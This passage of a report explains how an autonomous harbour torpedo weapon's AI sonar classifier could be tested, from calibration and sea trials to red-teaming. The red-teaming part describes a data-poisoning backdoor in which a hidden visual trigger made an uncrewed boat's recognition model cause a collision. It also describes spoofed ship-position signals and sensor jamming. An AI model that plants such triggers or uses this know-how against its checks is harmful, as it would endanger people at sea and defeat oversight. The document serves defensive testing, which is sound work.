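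DOT&E concluded that Knifefish needed further development and recommended more testing in environments where nobody had yet assessed it. The Navy had already approved low-rate production in August 2019, three months after the missions, as NAVSEA's *US Navy’s Knifefish UUV Program Achieves Milestone C* (2019) announced. Janes' *GDMS delivers first LRIP Knifefish SMCM UUV system to USN* reports delivery of the first of five systems under a $44.6 million contract. The Navy later agreed to pay $72.8 million to upgrade all five so that they could work in deeper water and identify targets in more complex surroundings, according to Shephard Media's *USN awards Knifefish retrofit to General Dynamics*. Part of the upgrade addressed the kind of condition that the 2019 test had left out.

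The programme's present state is less clear. The Navy designed Knifefish for the mine-hunting equipment of its Littoral Combat Ships, but DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, which covers fiscal year 2025, does not list it among that equipment. The omission does not prove that the Navy has cancelled it. HigherGov's *Small and Medium Unmanned Undersea Vehicles*, a commercial summary of the 2026 budget request, describes continuing upgrades and a move of the work into a broader technology effort. When the Navy prepared to clear Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz in April 2026, DefenseScoop's *Navy to use underwater drones to help clear Iranian mines* (2026) named Knifefish as a possible tool, but the military did not say which vehicles it would send.

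### Results by condition

The results of a sealed test can still mislead if they are reported only as an average. Testers should break them down by vessel type, range, sea state and water layer. The layers matter because sound bends towards colder water, where it travels more slowly. On a summer afternoon, a warm surface layer can bend a ship's noise downwards, so a hydrophone near the surface barely detects it at a distance.

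Eight vessel types, three ranges, three sea states and two kinds of layering make 144 combinations. Testers would need about 430,000 trials without an error to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for each combination, so they have to decide which distinctions matter most.

Hashemi and colleagues trained a second model to predict, from facts about a ship and its passage, whether a ship classifier had identified it correctly. A model that always predicted a correct identification would have been right 61.7% of the time. Using the ship's length and speed raised accuracy to 72.5%, while using distance alone added almost nothing. Longer passenger and cargo ships were easier to classify, but longer tankers and tugs were harder, so these effects would partly cancel out in a report broken down by length alone.

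That study does not rule out an effect of range, because every ship was within 2 km and the training data covered the same distances as the test. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025) cites studies in which accuracy fell by 10 points or more when the range or the shape of the seabed changed, so a weapon trained on ships within 2 km may be less accurate at 5 km.

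Within each group, the report should still give the twelve counts of the four-label specification instead of one accuracy figure, because accuracy counts harmless and serious mistakes alike. The most common mistake by UniqueShip's best classifier, for example, was confusing cargo ships with tankers, which is harmless.

### Checking calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. *Uncertainty Calibration for Deep Audio Classifiers* (2022) gives the example of a model that assigns a score of 0.4 to a label. About 40% of the sounds that get this score should really have that label. To check this, testers sort the contacts into bands by score and compare each band's average score with its share of correct answers. Suppose a test with 1,000 contacts gives these results.

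| Confidence score | Contacts | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 55% | 5 points |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 70% | 10 points |
| Above 0.9 | 500 | 0.97 | 85% | 12 points |

Weighting each gap by its band's share of contacts gives the expected calibration error, which is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 10 points. The top band is the most worrying because a weapon would act on those scores. They imply a 3% error rate, but the real rate is 15%. Engineers can often correct this by rescaling the scores, and must then check the result on new recordings.

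Small tests make calibration look worse than it is. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten contacts a score of 0.9, the share it gets right will differ from 90% by about 7 points on average. The formula counts gaps in both directions as errors, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling. *Active Bayesian Assessment for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) found that the usual estimate greatly overstates the error with 100 test cases, and that a Bayesian estimate does better. It also found that calibration varies widely between classes. The harbour weapon's scores for "attacking", the only label that releases a torpedo, therefore need a separate check, since good calibration on freighters could hide bad calibration on that label.

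Even a calibrated score is accurate only for the mix of vessels in the test. If half the test contacts are attackers, a calibrated score of 0.97 for "attacking" means the odds are about 32 to 1 that the contact is an attacker. At the harbour's base rate, a contact with the same score has only about 1 chance in 3,100 of being one. Testers who know the base rate can correct for this, but a crew reading "0.97" on a screen probably won't.

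### Unfamiliar vessels and abstention

Engineers also need to test the weapon's "unknown" label. They can remove one vessel type, such as dredgers, from the training data, retrain the model and check how it labels dredgers, then repeat this for every other type. Because each round tests a slightly different model, this evaluates the training method more than the finished weapon. The team that holds the sealed set should therefore add to it a few vessel types that the developer has never had data on, along with other sounds such as whales, pile-driving and anchor chains.

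Machine-learning researchers call this problem open-set recognition. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes a once-common method that rejected any input whose highest score fell below a threshold. This method assumes that unfamiliar things get low scores, which can be false, and the range of possible unfamiliar sounds is very wide. Other methods compare the network's internal response to an input with its usual responses to known classes, and reject the input if its response is too far from all of them. Tyagi's system similarly compares a new recording with stored ones and can report no match.

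Whichever method the developer chooses, the scoring must not reward a weapon for abstaining whenever a contact is difficult. Suppose testers use 200 simulated attackers and 10,000 harmless ships. Version A never abstains. It detects 198 attackers, or 99%, but would attack 10 harmless ships. Version B detects 168 attackers, or 84%, misses 2 and abstains on the other 30. It would attack 1 harmless ship and abstains on 400. If the report left out abstentions, B would appear to detect 168 of 170 attackers, or 98.8%, almost the same rate as A's.

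B may still be the better weapon, because it makes a tenth as many wrongful attacks. But it abstains on 4% of harmless ships, which gives the base 2,000 reports a year to check, or between five and six a day. The test report should give the abstention rate for each type of vessel, as a share of all contacts of that type. A weapon with an acceptable overall rate may be useless if most of its abstentions are on real attackers. Attackers might also try to sound unfamiliar so that the weapon abstains.

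### What simulation can add

A simulator can produce thousands of versions of an event that no recording programme will capture, such as a torpedo launch beside a ferry in a winter storm. Engineers usually start with a recorded or calculated source sound, model how it would travel through the water to the hydrophone, and then add background noise. They can also vary one condition, such as range, while keeping everything else fixed, which is never possible with real traffic, and find the point at which the classifier fails.

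Engineers should also test the simulator by comparing its predictions with measurements they did not use to build it. *Neural Radiated-Noise Fields for Unmanned Underwater Vehicle Noise Spectrum Prediction* (2026) describes a model trained to predict an underwater vehicle's noise at different positions. On runs left out of the training data, its predictions were off by 3.7 decibels on average, a factor of about 2.3 in sound power. If power falls with the square of distance, that is equivalent to misjudging the distance to the vehicle by a factor of about 1.5.

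The average also hides where the model did worst. Its errors grew as the vehicle approached the hydrophone, and it performed worse when the depth changed than when the run changed. At close range, people would have the least time to correct a weapon's wrong decision, so a good average over the whole run would not be enough to approve such a simulator.

Even when simulated sound levels are accurate, the classifier may respond differently to simulated and real sound. Testers can check this directly by recreating 3,000 real passages in the simulator and running the classifier on both the recordings and the copies. If the classifier raises six false alarms on the recordings and two on the copies, the simulator makes the task too easy. If it raises six on each but for different ships, the totals match only by chance, and the simulator has not reproduced whatever makes a ship hard to classify.

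A successful comparison supports the simulator only for conditions like those compared. If nobody has modelled a damaged propeller, three million simulated passages will provide no evidence about damaged propellers. The test report should therefore list simulated and real trials in separate columns. Simulation is most convincing when it finds a failure, because testers can then try to reproduce it with a real ship.

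### Measuring coverage of the operating envelope

Someone still has to judge whether these tests cover the conditions for which the navy wants to approve the weapon. A list of conditions helps, but it gives a rare combination the same weight as a common one. Wiesbrock proposes adding probabilities to the list, so that the operating envelope becomes a probability distribution. Testers state how common each condition is and how the conditions depend on one another, and algorithms then calculate how often each combination should occur. Testers can draw representative cases from this distribution or compare it with their existing recordings.

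How often each combination of conditions occurs depends on how the conditions are related. Suppose half the harbour's traffic comes in summer and half in winter, and the sea is rough for 10% of summer passages and 40% of winter ones. The combinations are then as follows.

| | Calm | Rough |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | 45% | 5% |
| Winter | 30% | 20% |

The sea is rough for 25% of passages overall. If season and sea state were independent, only 12.5% of passages would be in rough winter seas, but the true figure is 20%.

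Coverage is the share of expected traffic that falls in combinations with enough trials. If the recording team stayed ashore during winter storms, its test set covers 80% of expected traffic, and more recordings on other days would not change that figure.

Coverage can be high even when testers have left out a rare combination that the weapon handles badly. Dredgers make 0.2% of passages, so if they work in all weathers, dredgers in rough winter seas make up 0.04%, or 20 passages a year. Testers could leave them out and still report 99.96% coverage, although a weapon that attacked one in ten of them would make two wrongful attacks a year. The report therefore also needs to list every combination without enough trials, however rare.

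The probabilities will be estimates, and the traffic may change after the test, as it did at the Canadian stations, so the navy should compare the probabilities with the contacts that the weapon records in use. It can also use the list of gaps to limit the operating envelope. For example, if nobody has tested the weapon in rough winter seas, the base can withdraw the weapon's authority to attack when a storm is forecast and let it only report what it detects.

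## Testing the whole weapon at sea

The harbour weapon would not be safe even if its recognition model never made a mistake. Suppose the model correctly detects that a submarine 3 km away is attacking. At 30 knots, the weapon's torpedo takes a little over three minutes to reach the submarine, and in that time a ferry at 12 knots travels about 1.2 km. A ferry that is well clear when the weapon fires may therefore move directly in front of the torpedo before it reaches the submarine.

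Faults elsewhere in the weapon can also give the model wrong information. If the compass is off by 5 degrees, the weapon's estimate of the position of a ship 3 km away will be wrong by about 260 metres. When the base relays the identities that ships report by radio, the weapon may assign a freighter's identity to a submarine beside it and treat the freighter as the submarine.

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the US Department of Defense's rules for operational testing of systems that use AI or act autonomously. Paragraph 3.2.b(3) requires testers to evaluate a model together with the components around it and the people who use it. The manual sets no error rate or number of trials, and paragraph 3.3.b lets test agencies decide how much testing is enough. It concentrates on models trained on labelled examples, as the harbour weapon's sonar model would be. Paragraph 1.1.b excludes generative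 AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. The manual would therefore not cover a language model that chose targets, though Directive 3000.09 would still apply to the weapon.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives programmes non-binding advice on developmental testing. Section 4.1.2 uses an undersea vehicle as its example and warns that an assembled system may fail despite "fully functioning" components. Testers may also overestimate a system if they give its components only ideal inputs, without the noise and delays of real hardware. Section 4.1.1 urges programmes to test continually instead of in separate stages. That helps engineers find faults early, but a weapon still needs to pass safer trials before it undergoes riskier ones.

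### In the laboratory

Testers begin with the weapon's real electronics and software on a bench, and replace the hydrophone signals with recorded sound. They measure how long each decision takes and whether the software gives the same answers as it did on the developer's computers. The answers may differ because engineers often compress a model to fit a small chip, and the manual tells testers to consider the effects of compression (3.2.b(3)(c)). Suppose they run 100,000 recordings through both versions and the answers differ on 40. That rate, 1 in 2,500, is 400 times the harbour limit of one wrongful attack per million passages. Most of the 40 may be harmless changes from "in passage" to "unknown", but someone has to check each one.

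The bench is also the safest place to test how the weapon moves between operating states. Suppose it has six states: transport, safe, listening, armed, firing and disabled. That makes 30 possible transitions (6 × 5). If the specification allows 12 of them, testers should try to force the other 18 as well, using low batteries, garbled messages and commands in the wrong order. Adding a seventh state in an update would create 12 more possible transitions. Under Directive 3000.09, which the guidebook excerpts, the Pentagon's test director can require extra testing of each new or revised state. Changes to the table of permitted transitions may require a new operational test of the whole system.

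If a release signal occurs in any state except "armed", the trials should stop until engineers have found the cause. Even a perfect result would not show how the weapon performs at sea, where the mooring sways, water gets into connectors and barnacles may muffle a hydrophone within a year.

### Unarmed runs on a range

Next the navy moors the weapon on a test range, with ballast in place of the torpedo so that the container floats as it would in service. Hired vessels follow planned tracks and record their own positions by satellite. Testers compare these positions with the weapon's estimates to measure its range and bearing errors in calm and rough water.

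The weapon's clock needs checking too. The UK government's *Atlantic Bastion plans advancing* says that submarines cannot rely entirely on satellite navigation and that conventional clocks drift. It describes trials of a more stable clock on the Royal Navy's uncrewed submarine Excalibur. If the harbour weapon's clock is 30 seconds out, the weapon will compare its bearing to a ship against a position that is 30 seconds too old or too new. A ship travelling at 12 knots moves about 185 metres in that time. Testers can introduce clock errors deliberately to find how large they must be before the weapon confuses two ships. The weapon should disarm itself well before errors reach that size, and also if it drifts from its mooring.

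Lost communications need similar testing. Suppose the weapon must receive a message every hour renewing its permission to operate, and disarms itself if none comes. Testers cut the link while the weapon is tracking a vessel, just before a renewal is due, and halfway through a message. They measure the longest time the weapon stays armed after the last valid renewal. They also test late messages. A relay buoy that stores and repeats signals might deliver an old renewal after a newer order to stop, and the weapon must then stay disarmed.

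Repeating an order to stop helps less when the failures share a cause. If each order has a 90% chance of arriving and the orders fail independently, at least one of three has a 99.9% chance of getting through. But if waves block the channel for two minutes, all three orders sent in that time will fail.

An abort order can also arrive too late. Suppose the base is 3 km from the weapon, so sound takes 2 seconds each way, and an officer needs 20 seconds to decide. If the weapon reports at the moment it fires, the order to stop reaches it 24 seconds later, by which time the torpedo has run about 370 metres. The order can stop the torpedo only if the torpedo has a guidance wire or its own receiver. Otherwise the weapon has to signal before firing and wait for a reply, which gives the attacker extra time. Testers should send the order at many different moments, including the last possible one.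 If all of 59 test aborts succeeded, that would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that more than 95% of aborts succeed under those conditions.

Before a run, testers should write down the limits for wind, waves and distance from other vessels, and give someone the authority to end the run when any limit is reached. CHIRP, a British confidential safety-reporting programme, describes an uncrewed vessel that capsized in busy water while returning to port. The weather risk was known, but the operators had extended the job beyond the vessel's planned limits. Range trials can't show how the weapon copes with ordinary traffic, because every vessel on the range follows the testers' plan.

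### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

Two US Navy tests of unarmed vessels went wrong off California in the summer of 2025. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that on 23 June a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not say whether a person or a technical fault had caused it. The Navy stopped the test, held a safety stand-down and added safety procedures.

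Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives a fuller account, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The test was meant to compare autonomy software from L3Harris and Anduril, and the crews were supposed to leave it off until the boats were well out to sea. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomous mode. Autonomous mode then came on in a boat running L3Harris's software, which required the boat to keep 80 metres from all other objects. L3Harris said the operator was not its employee.

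A boat on a short towline cannot keep 80 metres from the boat towing it. The software may therefore have been following its specification when the boat first sped away, and a test of the distance rule in open water would have found nothing wrong. It is unclear why the boat later turned back towards the man in the water. The captain could not take control of it. Afterwards the boats got a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. The equivalent for the harbour weapon would be a lock that no message can override and that a crew removes by hand after laying the weapon.

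Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a republished Reuters report, describes the other accident, which happened during a demonstration in July. One drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit the stalled boat's starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside suppliers' autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment, so this explanation rests on one anonymous source. If it is right, separate tests of each company's product could easily have missed the fault.

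After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to Dawn. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy unit that buys drone boats also came under review after a series of setbacks.

The guidebook, which appeared a few weeks later, warns in section 4.2.5 against a "fly-fix-fly" approach, in which engineers address a safety failure only after it happens. The physical button was a fix of this kind. Because the boats carried no explosives, the Navy could learn from the mistake with relatively little harm.

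Surface trials reported in 2026 went better. Shephard's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) reports that a T38 Devil Ray drone boat operated for 192 hours without crew or escort boats, travelling about 400 nautical miles into the Pacific and back. Leidos, which built the larger Sea Hunter, says in Defense Daily's *Leidos MUSVs Successfully Operated With Navy At RIMPAC, Carrier Strike Group* (2026) that the vessel also operated autonomously during RIMPAC, a multinational exercise. These are good signs for endurance and navigation, but neither account covers decisions about targets. In 192 hours, the harbour weapon would encounter only about 1,100 ships, so even a trial of that length without mistakes would only rule out error rates above roughly 1 in 370.

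### Silent recording among real traffic

Once the weapon works on the range, the navy can moor it in the harbour approach, still without a torpedo. The software runs as if the weapon were armed, but a command to fire only adds an entry to a log. Staff at the base identify each vessel by other means and compare their identification with the weapon's label. The weapon should keep recording for several minutes after each logged attack, so that engineers can calculate which other ships a torpedo would have passed.

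At about 137 ships a day, the weapon encounters 3,000 ships in 22 days and 30,000 in 219 days. If it made no wrongful attacks, testers could use the zero-failure formula to rule out wrongful-attack rates above 1 in 1,000 after 22 days and above 1 in 10,000 after 219 days, provided that the ship passages are independent and representative.

The recording will still contain few of the vessels most likely to confuse the weapon. The table uses the traffic figures from earlier sections and assumes that two foreign submarines a year cross the approach submerged.

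| Event | Times a year | Expected in 3,000 passages | Expected in 30,000 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dredger | 100 | 6 | 60 |
| Harmless vessel running at the base at high speed | 50 | 3 | 30 |
| Dredger in a rough winter sea | 20 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Submerged foreign submarine | 2 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Real attacker | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

These are averages over the year, so what a recording captures depends on when it starts. If the navy begins on 1 April, a seven-month recording ends in early November and may not include a dredger in a winter storm. Even over 30,000 passages, there is about a 30% chance that no submerged submarine will pass. The recording will probably include no real attacker either, so it can't show whether the weapon would detect one.

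A clean record also provides little evidence about error rates near the harbour limit. A weapon that wrongly attacked 1 ship in 100,000, ten times the limit, would have a 74% chance of making no mistakes in 30,000 passages.

The navy can stage some of the missing cases by hiring a dredger in January or borrowing a submarine from an ally. Large exercises also bring submarines together. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports that the US Navy tested AI-powered sonar against submarines during RIMPAC. The test report should keep staged passages separate from ordinary ones, because twenty crossings by one hired dredger provide evidence about only that dredger.

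Silent recording puts nobody in danger, so testers can let it continue after a mistake and learn whether the mistake recurs. They should pause it if the base can no longer identify the passing ships, or if someone changes the software. If the log shows that the weapon would have attacked a harmless ship, firing trials should not begin until engineers understand why, and testers should still count the error after it is fixed. The recording can't show what would happen after a real shot. Nearby ships might stop, turn or call for help, and the weapon would have to classify vessels behaving in ways it had never recorded.

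### Inert torpedoes and instrumented targets

The navy has to fire a torpedo to find out where it goes, so it returns to the range with exercise torpedoes, which carry no explosive and can be recovered. The target might be an uncrewed barge playing recorded submarine noise, with hydrophones and a satellite receiver on board. A second barge behind it could play the sound of a ferry. Testers record which barge the torpedo pursues, how close it comes to each, and whether it shuts itself down after a miss.

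A real submarine makes a more convincing target, if the testers can keep the torpedo from hitting it. Naval News' *Royal Navy concludes 3-day trial with new ‘Mod 1’ Spearfish torpedo* describes how HMS Talent fired three torpedoes at itself, while a difference in depth kept the torpedoes away from the submarine. The torpedoes were then recovered, and analysis of the data began. The drawback is that the torpedo never completes its final approach, when a ferry close to the target would be in most danger.

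Range staff should cancel a firing if an outside vessel enters the area, and shut the torpedo down if they lose track of it or it leaves its planned zone. Each firing is expensive and takes up range time, so there will be few. If the torpedo pursues the correct barge in all 20 runs, the navy can rule out only error rates above about 14%.

The main underwater result of 2026 came from a trial of this kind on 13 September, when Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo at a British range in Scotland. Military Times' *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible* (2026) quotes the US Navy as saying that the launch validated the mechanical, electrical and software integration of the torpedo with the vehicle. This was an achievement because the torpedo was too long for Excalibur's payload bay and engineers had to hang it beneath the hull. OKdiario's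 *Primera vez para el Reino Unido y EEUU* (2026) reports the Royal Navy as saying that the torpedo was inert and recoverable, and that neither it nor the vehicle was designed for such a launch.

According to The Maritime Executive's *AUKUS Partners Test-Fire Torpedo From Drone Submarine off Scotland* (2026), the torpedo was fired remotely, and it is unclear how Excalibur and its control centre exchange information about the submarine's surroundings. The trial therefore showed that an uncrewed submarine can launch this torpedo, but not whether one could choose a target safely. TechRadar's *US, UK Navy launch heavyweight torpedo from unmanned vessel* (2026) reports that the launch came only seven months after approval. A follow-on project will examine command and control using a different vehicle, Anduril's Dive-XL. Some of the evidence from Excalibur may carry over, but the new combination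 will need its own integration tests.

### Several weapons together

Suppose the navy moors two harbour weapons a kilometre apart, and each has passed every trial alone. An attacker appears and one weapon correctly fires at it. The other then detects a torpedo launch and a torpedo running at speed, which is the evidence the specification requires for an attack. If a ferry is close to the launch point, the second weapon may trace the launch to the ferry and fire at it. Both models have recognised the sounds correctly, and no test of a single weapon would have revealed the problem.

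Testers can check for this by firing an inert torpedo from one weapon while the other records silently, with vessels at several positions near the launch point. They should repeat the trial with the link between the weapons cut, because a weapon that relies on a warning from its neighbour will fail when the warning doesn't arrive. If the weapons share classifications, testers must also make sure neither weapon counts its own report as independent confirmation when the other repeats it. Any logged attack on a vessel near the launch point should end the trial and keep the weapons from operating together.

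In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about AI agents, which plan and act over many steps. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and argue that valid outputs from individual components can conflict once the components work together. Their analysis excludes classical machine learning, so it applies to a sonar model only by analogy, but the two-weapon problem doesn't depend on how the software works.

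Public trials with several vessels have been short. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* describes a demonstration near Long Beach that lasted about three and a half hours. The companies say it included coordinated operations by several vessels, mission changes and emergency responses to system failures. In that time testers could confirm that these functions work, but could not measure how often they fail. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* (2026) raises a harder case, in which an uncrewed vessel loses the ship that controls it. To test a similar loss in a group of harbour weapons, testers could switch off whichever unit coordinates the rest and check that the others disarm themselves.

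### Tests with ordinary crews

The last trials before fielding are operational tests, in which a regular crew takes over the weapon. Engineers may watch but should not help. Testers keep the torpedo inert and add simulated attackers to the traffic without telling the crew. They count wrongful and missed attacks as before, and also measure whether the crew understands the weapon.

The manual explicitly includes this in operational testing. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope (3.3.a(3)(d)), and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour (3.3.a(3)(f)). Test organisations must also support monitoring of the fielded system, for example through automatic alerts and ways to disengage it or return it to an earlier version or safer mode (4.3.b(5)).

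One way to test how well operators predict the weapon's behaviour is to describe a situation to each operator, ask what the weapon will do, and then run the same situation on the weapon. Suppose 12 operators make 40 predictions each and get 456 of the 480 right, or 95%. The 24 mistakes matter more than the average. If an operator expects an attack and the weapon doesn't attack, the base may lose time. If the weapon attacks when the operator didn't expect it to, nobody will have warned the ships nearby. The test report should therefore count the two kinds of mistake separately.

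An instructor can test a crew's reactions by making the weapon do something unexpected, such as arming itself early, and timing how long the crew takes to notice and order it to stop. The crew fails if the order comes too late to prevent a shot, even if the weapon would not have fired on that occasion. Several failures should halt the trial until engineers improve the display or the navy improves the training. If all ten crews tested succeed, the navy can claim with 95% confidence only that more than 74% of such crews would succeed.

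Crews also behave differently when they know they are being tested. An operator who expects a fault every afternoon will watch the screen closely, but one who has seen nothing but freighters for four months may not. The navy can measure this more realistically by leaving an unarmed weapon with a crew for several months and introducing a single unannounced fault on a quiet night.

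## Red-teaming: searching for what makes the weapon attack wrongly

A red team tries to make the harbour weapon, still without a torpedo, log a decision to fire at a vessel that is not attacking. Its members keep changing the ship, the weather and the messages until they succeed or run out of time. In most of the trials so far, testers instead test the weapon on whatever ships arrive or stage cases from a plan. *Organization Matters* (2025) traces red-teaming to armed forces, which simulated an adversary's tactics to find weaknesses in their own plans. It later spread to cybersecurity and business.

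### What a finding proves

One reproducible failure disproves the claim that the weapon never fires at a ship launching a rescue boat. Like any red-team result, though, it doesn't show how often the weapon makes errors in ordinary traffic.

The navy can still compare a finding with its limit of one wrongful attack in 20 years if it knows how often the condition occurs. Suppose drifting freighters launch rescue boats five times a year, and the weapon would have fired on the boats in four of ten fresh trials. That implies about two wrongful attacks a year, 40 times the limit. Ten trials leave a wide margin of error, but even a failure rate of 12%, the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, would mean 0.6 wrongful attacks a year, or 12 times the limit. The total could be higher, since the team may have missed other conditions.

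A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that the weapon has a serious hidden fault, and the red team would find such a fault 80% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 17%. If the team would find such a fault only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 44%.

### Setting up the team

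*A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) sets out one of the first red-teaming procedures for vessels that steer themselves. The red team agrees the scope with the system's owner, gathers information about likely threats, tries out attacks, reports with suggested repairs, and retests. Its checklist covers what is off limits, whom to call if something goes wrong, how the team will disclose weaknesses and when it must finish. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen, 2025) similarly recommends that AI red teams adopt the formal rules of engagement that cybersecurity teams use, partly so that each side can hold the other to account.

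The scope must also specify how much the team may know about the weapon. A team without inside information learns what an outsider could do to it. A team with the model, its training data and the source code will usually find faults faster, and also learns what a spy or an angry employee could do. The navy needs both kinds of search. Paragraph 3.7.a(2) of the Department of Defense's manual on operational testing requires programme managers to give testers the training data and the model's technical specifications. Under paragraph 4.1.c(1), test organisations are to seek this access through the purchase contract, which matters because a developer who has already been paid has little reason to hand anything over.

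The red team should not work for the programme office, because every finding delays that office's schedule. An outside office should pay the team's members and reward them for finding failures that others can reproduce. The programme office may dispute a finding in writing, but it should not be able to delete one.

### From hypothesis to finding

Before touching the weapon, the team lists ways it might fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method, makes this list more systematic. For each command in a system, analysts consider four types of failure: the command is missing, it comes when it shouldn't, it comes too early, too late or out of order, or it lasts too long or ends too soon. The harbour weapon has at least five commands: arm, renew permission, fire, abort and disarm. Applying the four types to these five commands gives 20 hypotheses, before the team considers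 the ships.

The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing autonomous systems describes a team that applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. This was not red-teaming in the full sense, because nobody was attacking the aircraft, but the team found 50 safety-critical issues that the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes had missed. One was that handovers between the human and the software were sometimes ambiguous. The findings led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures.

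People are better than software at inventing hypotheses, but worse at working through the variations. In the rescue boat example, a simulator could vary the distance to the ship and the delay between the boat's splash and the start of its engine, with 100 values of each. Running the recognition model on all 10,000 combinations would take about 17 minutes at a tenth of a second each. The guidebook describes tools that concentrate on regions where a system's output changes quickly, such as around the delay at which the label flips from "unknown" to "attacking". Boat crews can then go to sea and stage the cases near that boundary.

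The team then tries to reproduce each failure, preferably with another ship on another day, and records the steps so that others can reproduce it too. A few unsuccessful attempts are not enough to dismiss a failure as a fluke. If the weapon fails on average once in 20 attempts, ten repeats will show no failure about 60% of the time.

### Harmless behaviour that looks hostile

Much of the search needs no enemy at all, because ordinary seamanship can look threatening to a weapon that only listens.

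When a freighter loses power, its engine noise stops and the weapon may lose track of it. When the engine restarts, the weapon may detect what seems to be a new vessel, already close to the base and with no history. If the crew drops anchor in the meantime, the chain makes a loud and unusual noise. A sharp turn can also be innocent, because when someone falls overboard, crews commonly turn hard and return along the ship's own track, which may point the bow at the base.

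Lowering a boat is probably the most dangerous of these actions. Under the four-label specification, the weapon is allowed to attack when it detects a torpedo launch from a vessel and a torpedo running towards the base or another ship. A rescue boat can sound similar, with a splash beside its ship followed by a small, fast propeller heading for the shore. A good model should be able to tell the two apart, but its training data may not include any recordings of rescue boats.

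A single emergency, such as an engine-room fire, can make a ship stop, lose power and lower its boats, while other ships turn sharply towards it to help. The team should therefore test sequences as well as single actions. Stopping, turning, losing power and lowering a boat can occur alone or in any order, which makes 64 sequences if no action is repeated. Software can simulate them all, and ship's captains, harbour pilots and lifeboat crews can choose the most realistic ones to stage. In every case, the weapon may label the ship "in passage" or "unknown", but never "attacking".

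### The model and its data

Someone who wants to cause a wrongful attack may start long before the weapon reaches the water, by altering the examples from which its model learns. This is called data poisoning. The attacker may try to make the model worse in general, which ordinary tests would probably reveal. A more dangerous version leaves the model working normally until a particular trigger appears.

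Walter and colleagues demonstrated this on the software of Bauza, the Royal Navy and University of Plymouth's experimental uncrewed boat, which carries anti-submarine sensors. If Bauza loses its link to shore, a recognition model takes over using a camera. The boat carries on if the camera shows a clear path and stops if the model detects an object. The team found no defences against attacks on the AI, no checks on the images entering the model and no second kind of sensor to confirm what the camera showed.

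The team then poisoned the stored training data so that the model misclassified a vessel whenever a particular marking was in view. At sea, the boat appeared to work normally until the marking came into the camera's view, then ran into the vessel. For the riskiest trials, the team put the same software on a much smaller boat and kept manual control of the throttle.

For the harbour weapon, the trigger might be a sound that makes the model label an innocent ship "attacking". The sealed test set would probably not reveal the trigger, because no ship in it would make that sound. Walter and colleagues also trained a detector for poisoned images, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.71. In a dataset with 100 poisoned images, such a detector would find 71, miss 29 and wrongly flag about 10 clean ones. Earlier research that they cite found that further training doesn't necessarily remove a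 trigger. It is safer to keep attackers away from the data by limiting who can change it, logging every change and comparing the files with protected copies.

Trying the attacks on a real boat also showed which ones are less worrying. Some require changes to the camera's images as they arrive, and anyone with that much access to the boat's computer could take control by simpler means. Sunlight affected how well the marking worked, and salt and water on the camera housing made both the attack and normal recognition less effective. The trial used an unarmed prototype with one kind of sensor, so its results don't carry over directly to sonar. The researchers were also not independent, because they came from the university that operates the boat. Still, they found a way to cause a collision that normal operation had not revealed.

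Paragraph 3.4.a of the US Department of Defense manual now requires survivability and lethality testing of AI-enabled systems to include data poisoning and attempts to deceive the model.

### False signals, networks and software

Attackers can also falsify the model's inputs without altering the model itself. Ocean News & Technology's *All Eyes on the Water*, a trade feature that promotes a camera-based alternative, cites an estimate that interference with satellite navigation affected more than 10,000 vessels in one quarter of 2025. It adds that in 2024 the signals ships use to report their identity and position briefly showed more than a hundred of them at an airport in Beirut.

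The base relays such signals to the harbour weapon, which uses them as evidence that a ship is in passage. The red team should delay the signals, remove them and make them contradict the sonar. The weapon may then reclassify ships from "in passage" to "unknown", but if it reclassifies even one as "attacking", it is treating missing evidence of innocence as evidence of attack.

Using more sensors makes a weapon harder to fool if an attacker has to deceive each one separately. Walter and colleagues recommend using several kinds but warn that an attacker might jam some of them, leaving the weapon to rely on one that is easier to fool. The team should therefore test the weapon with each sensor disabled in turn.

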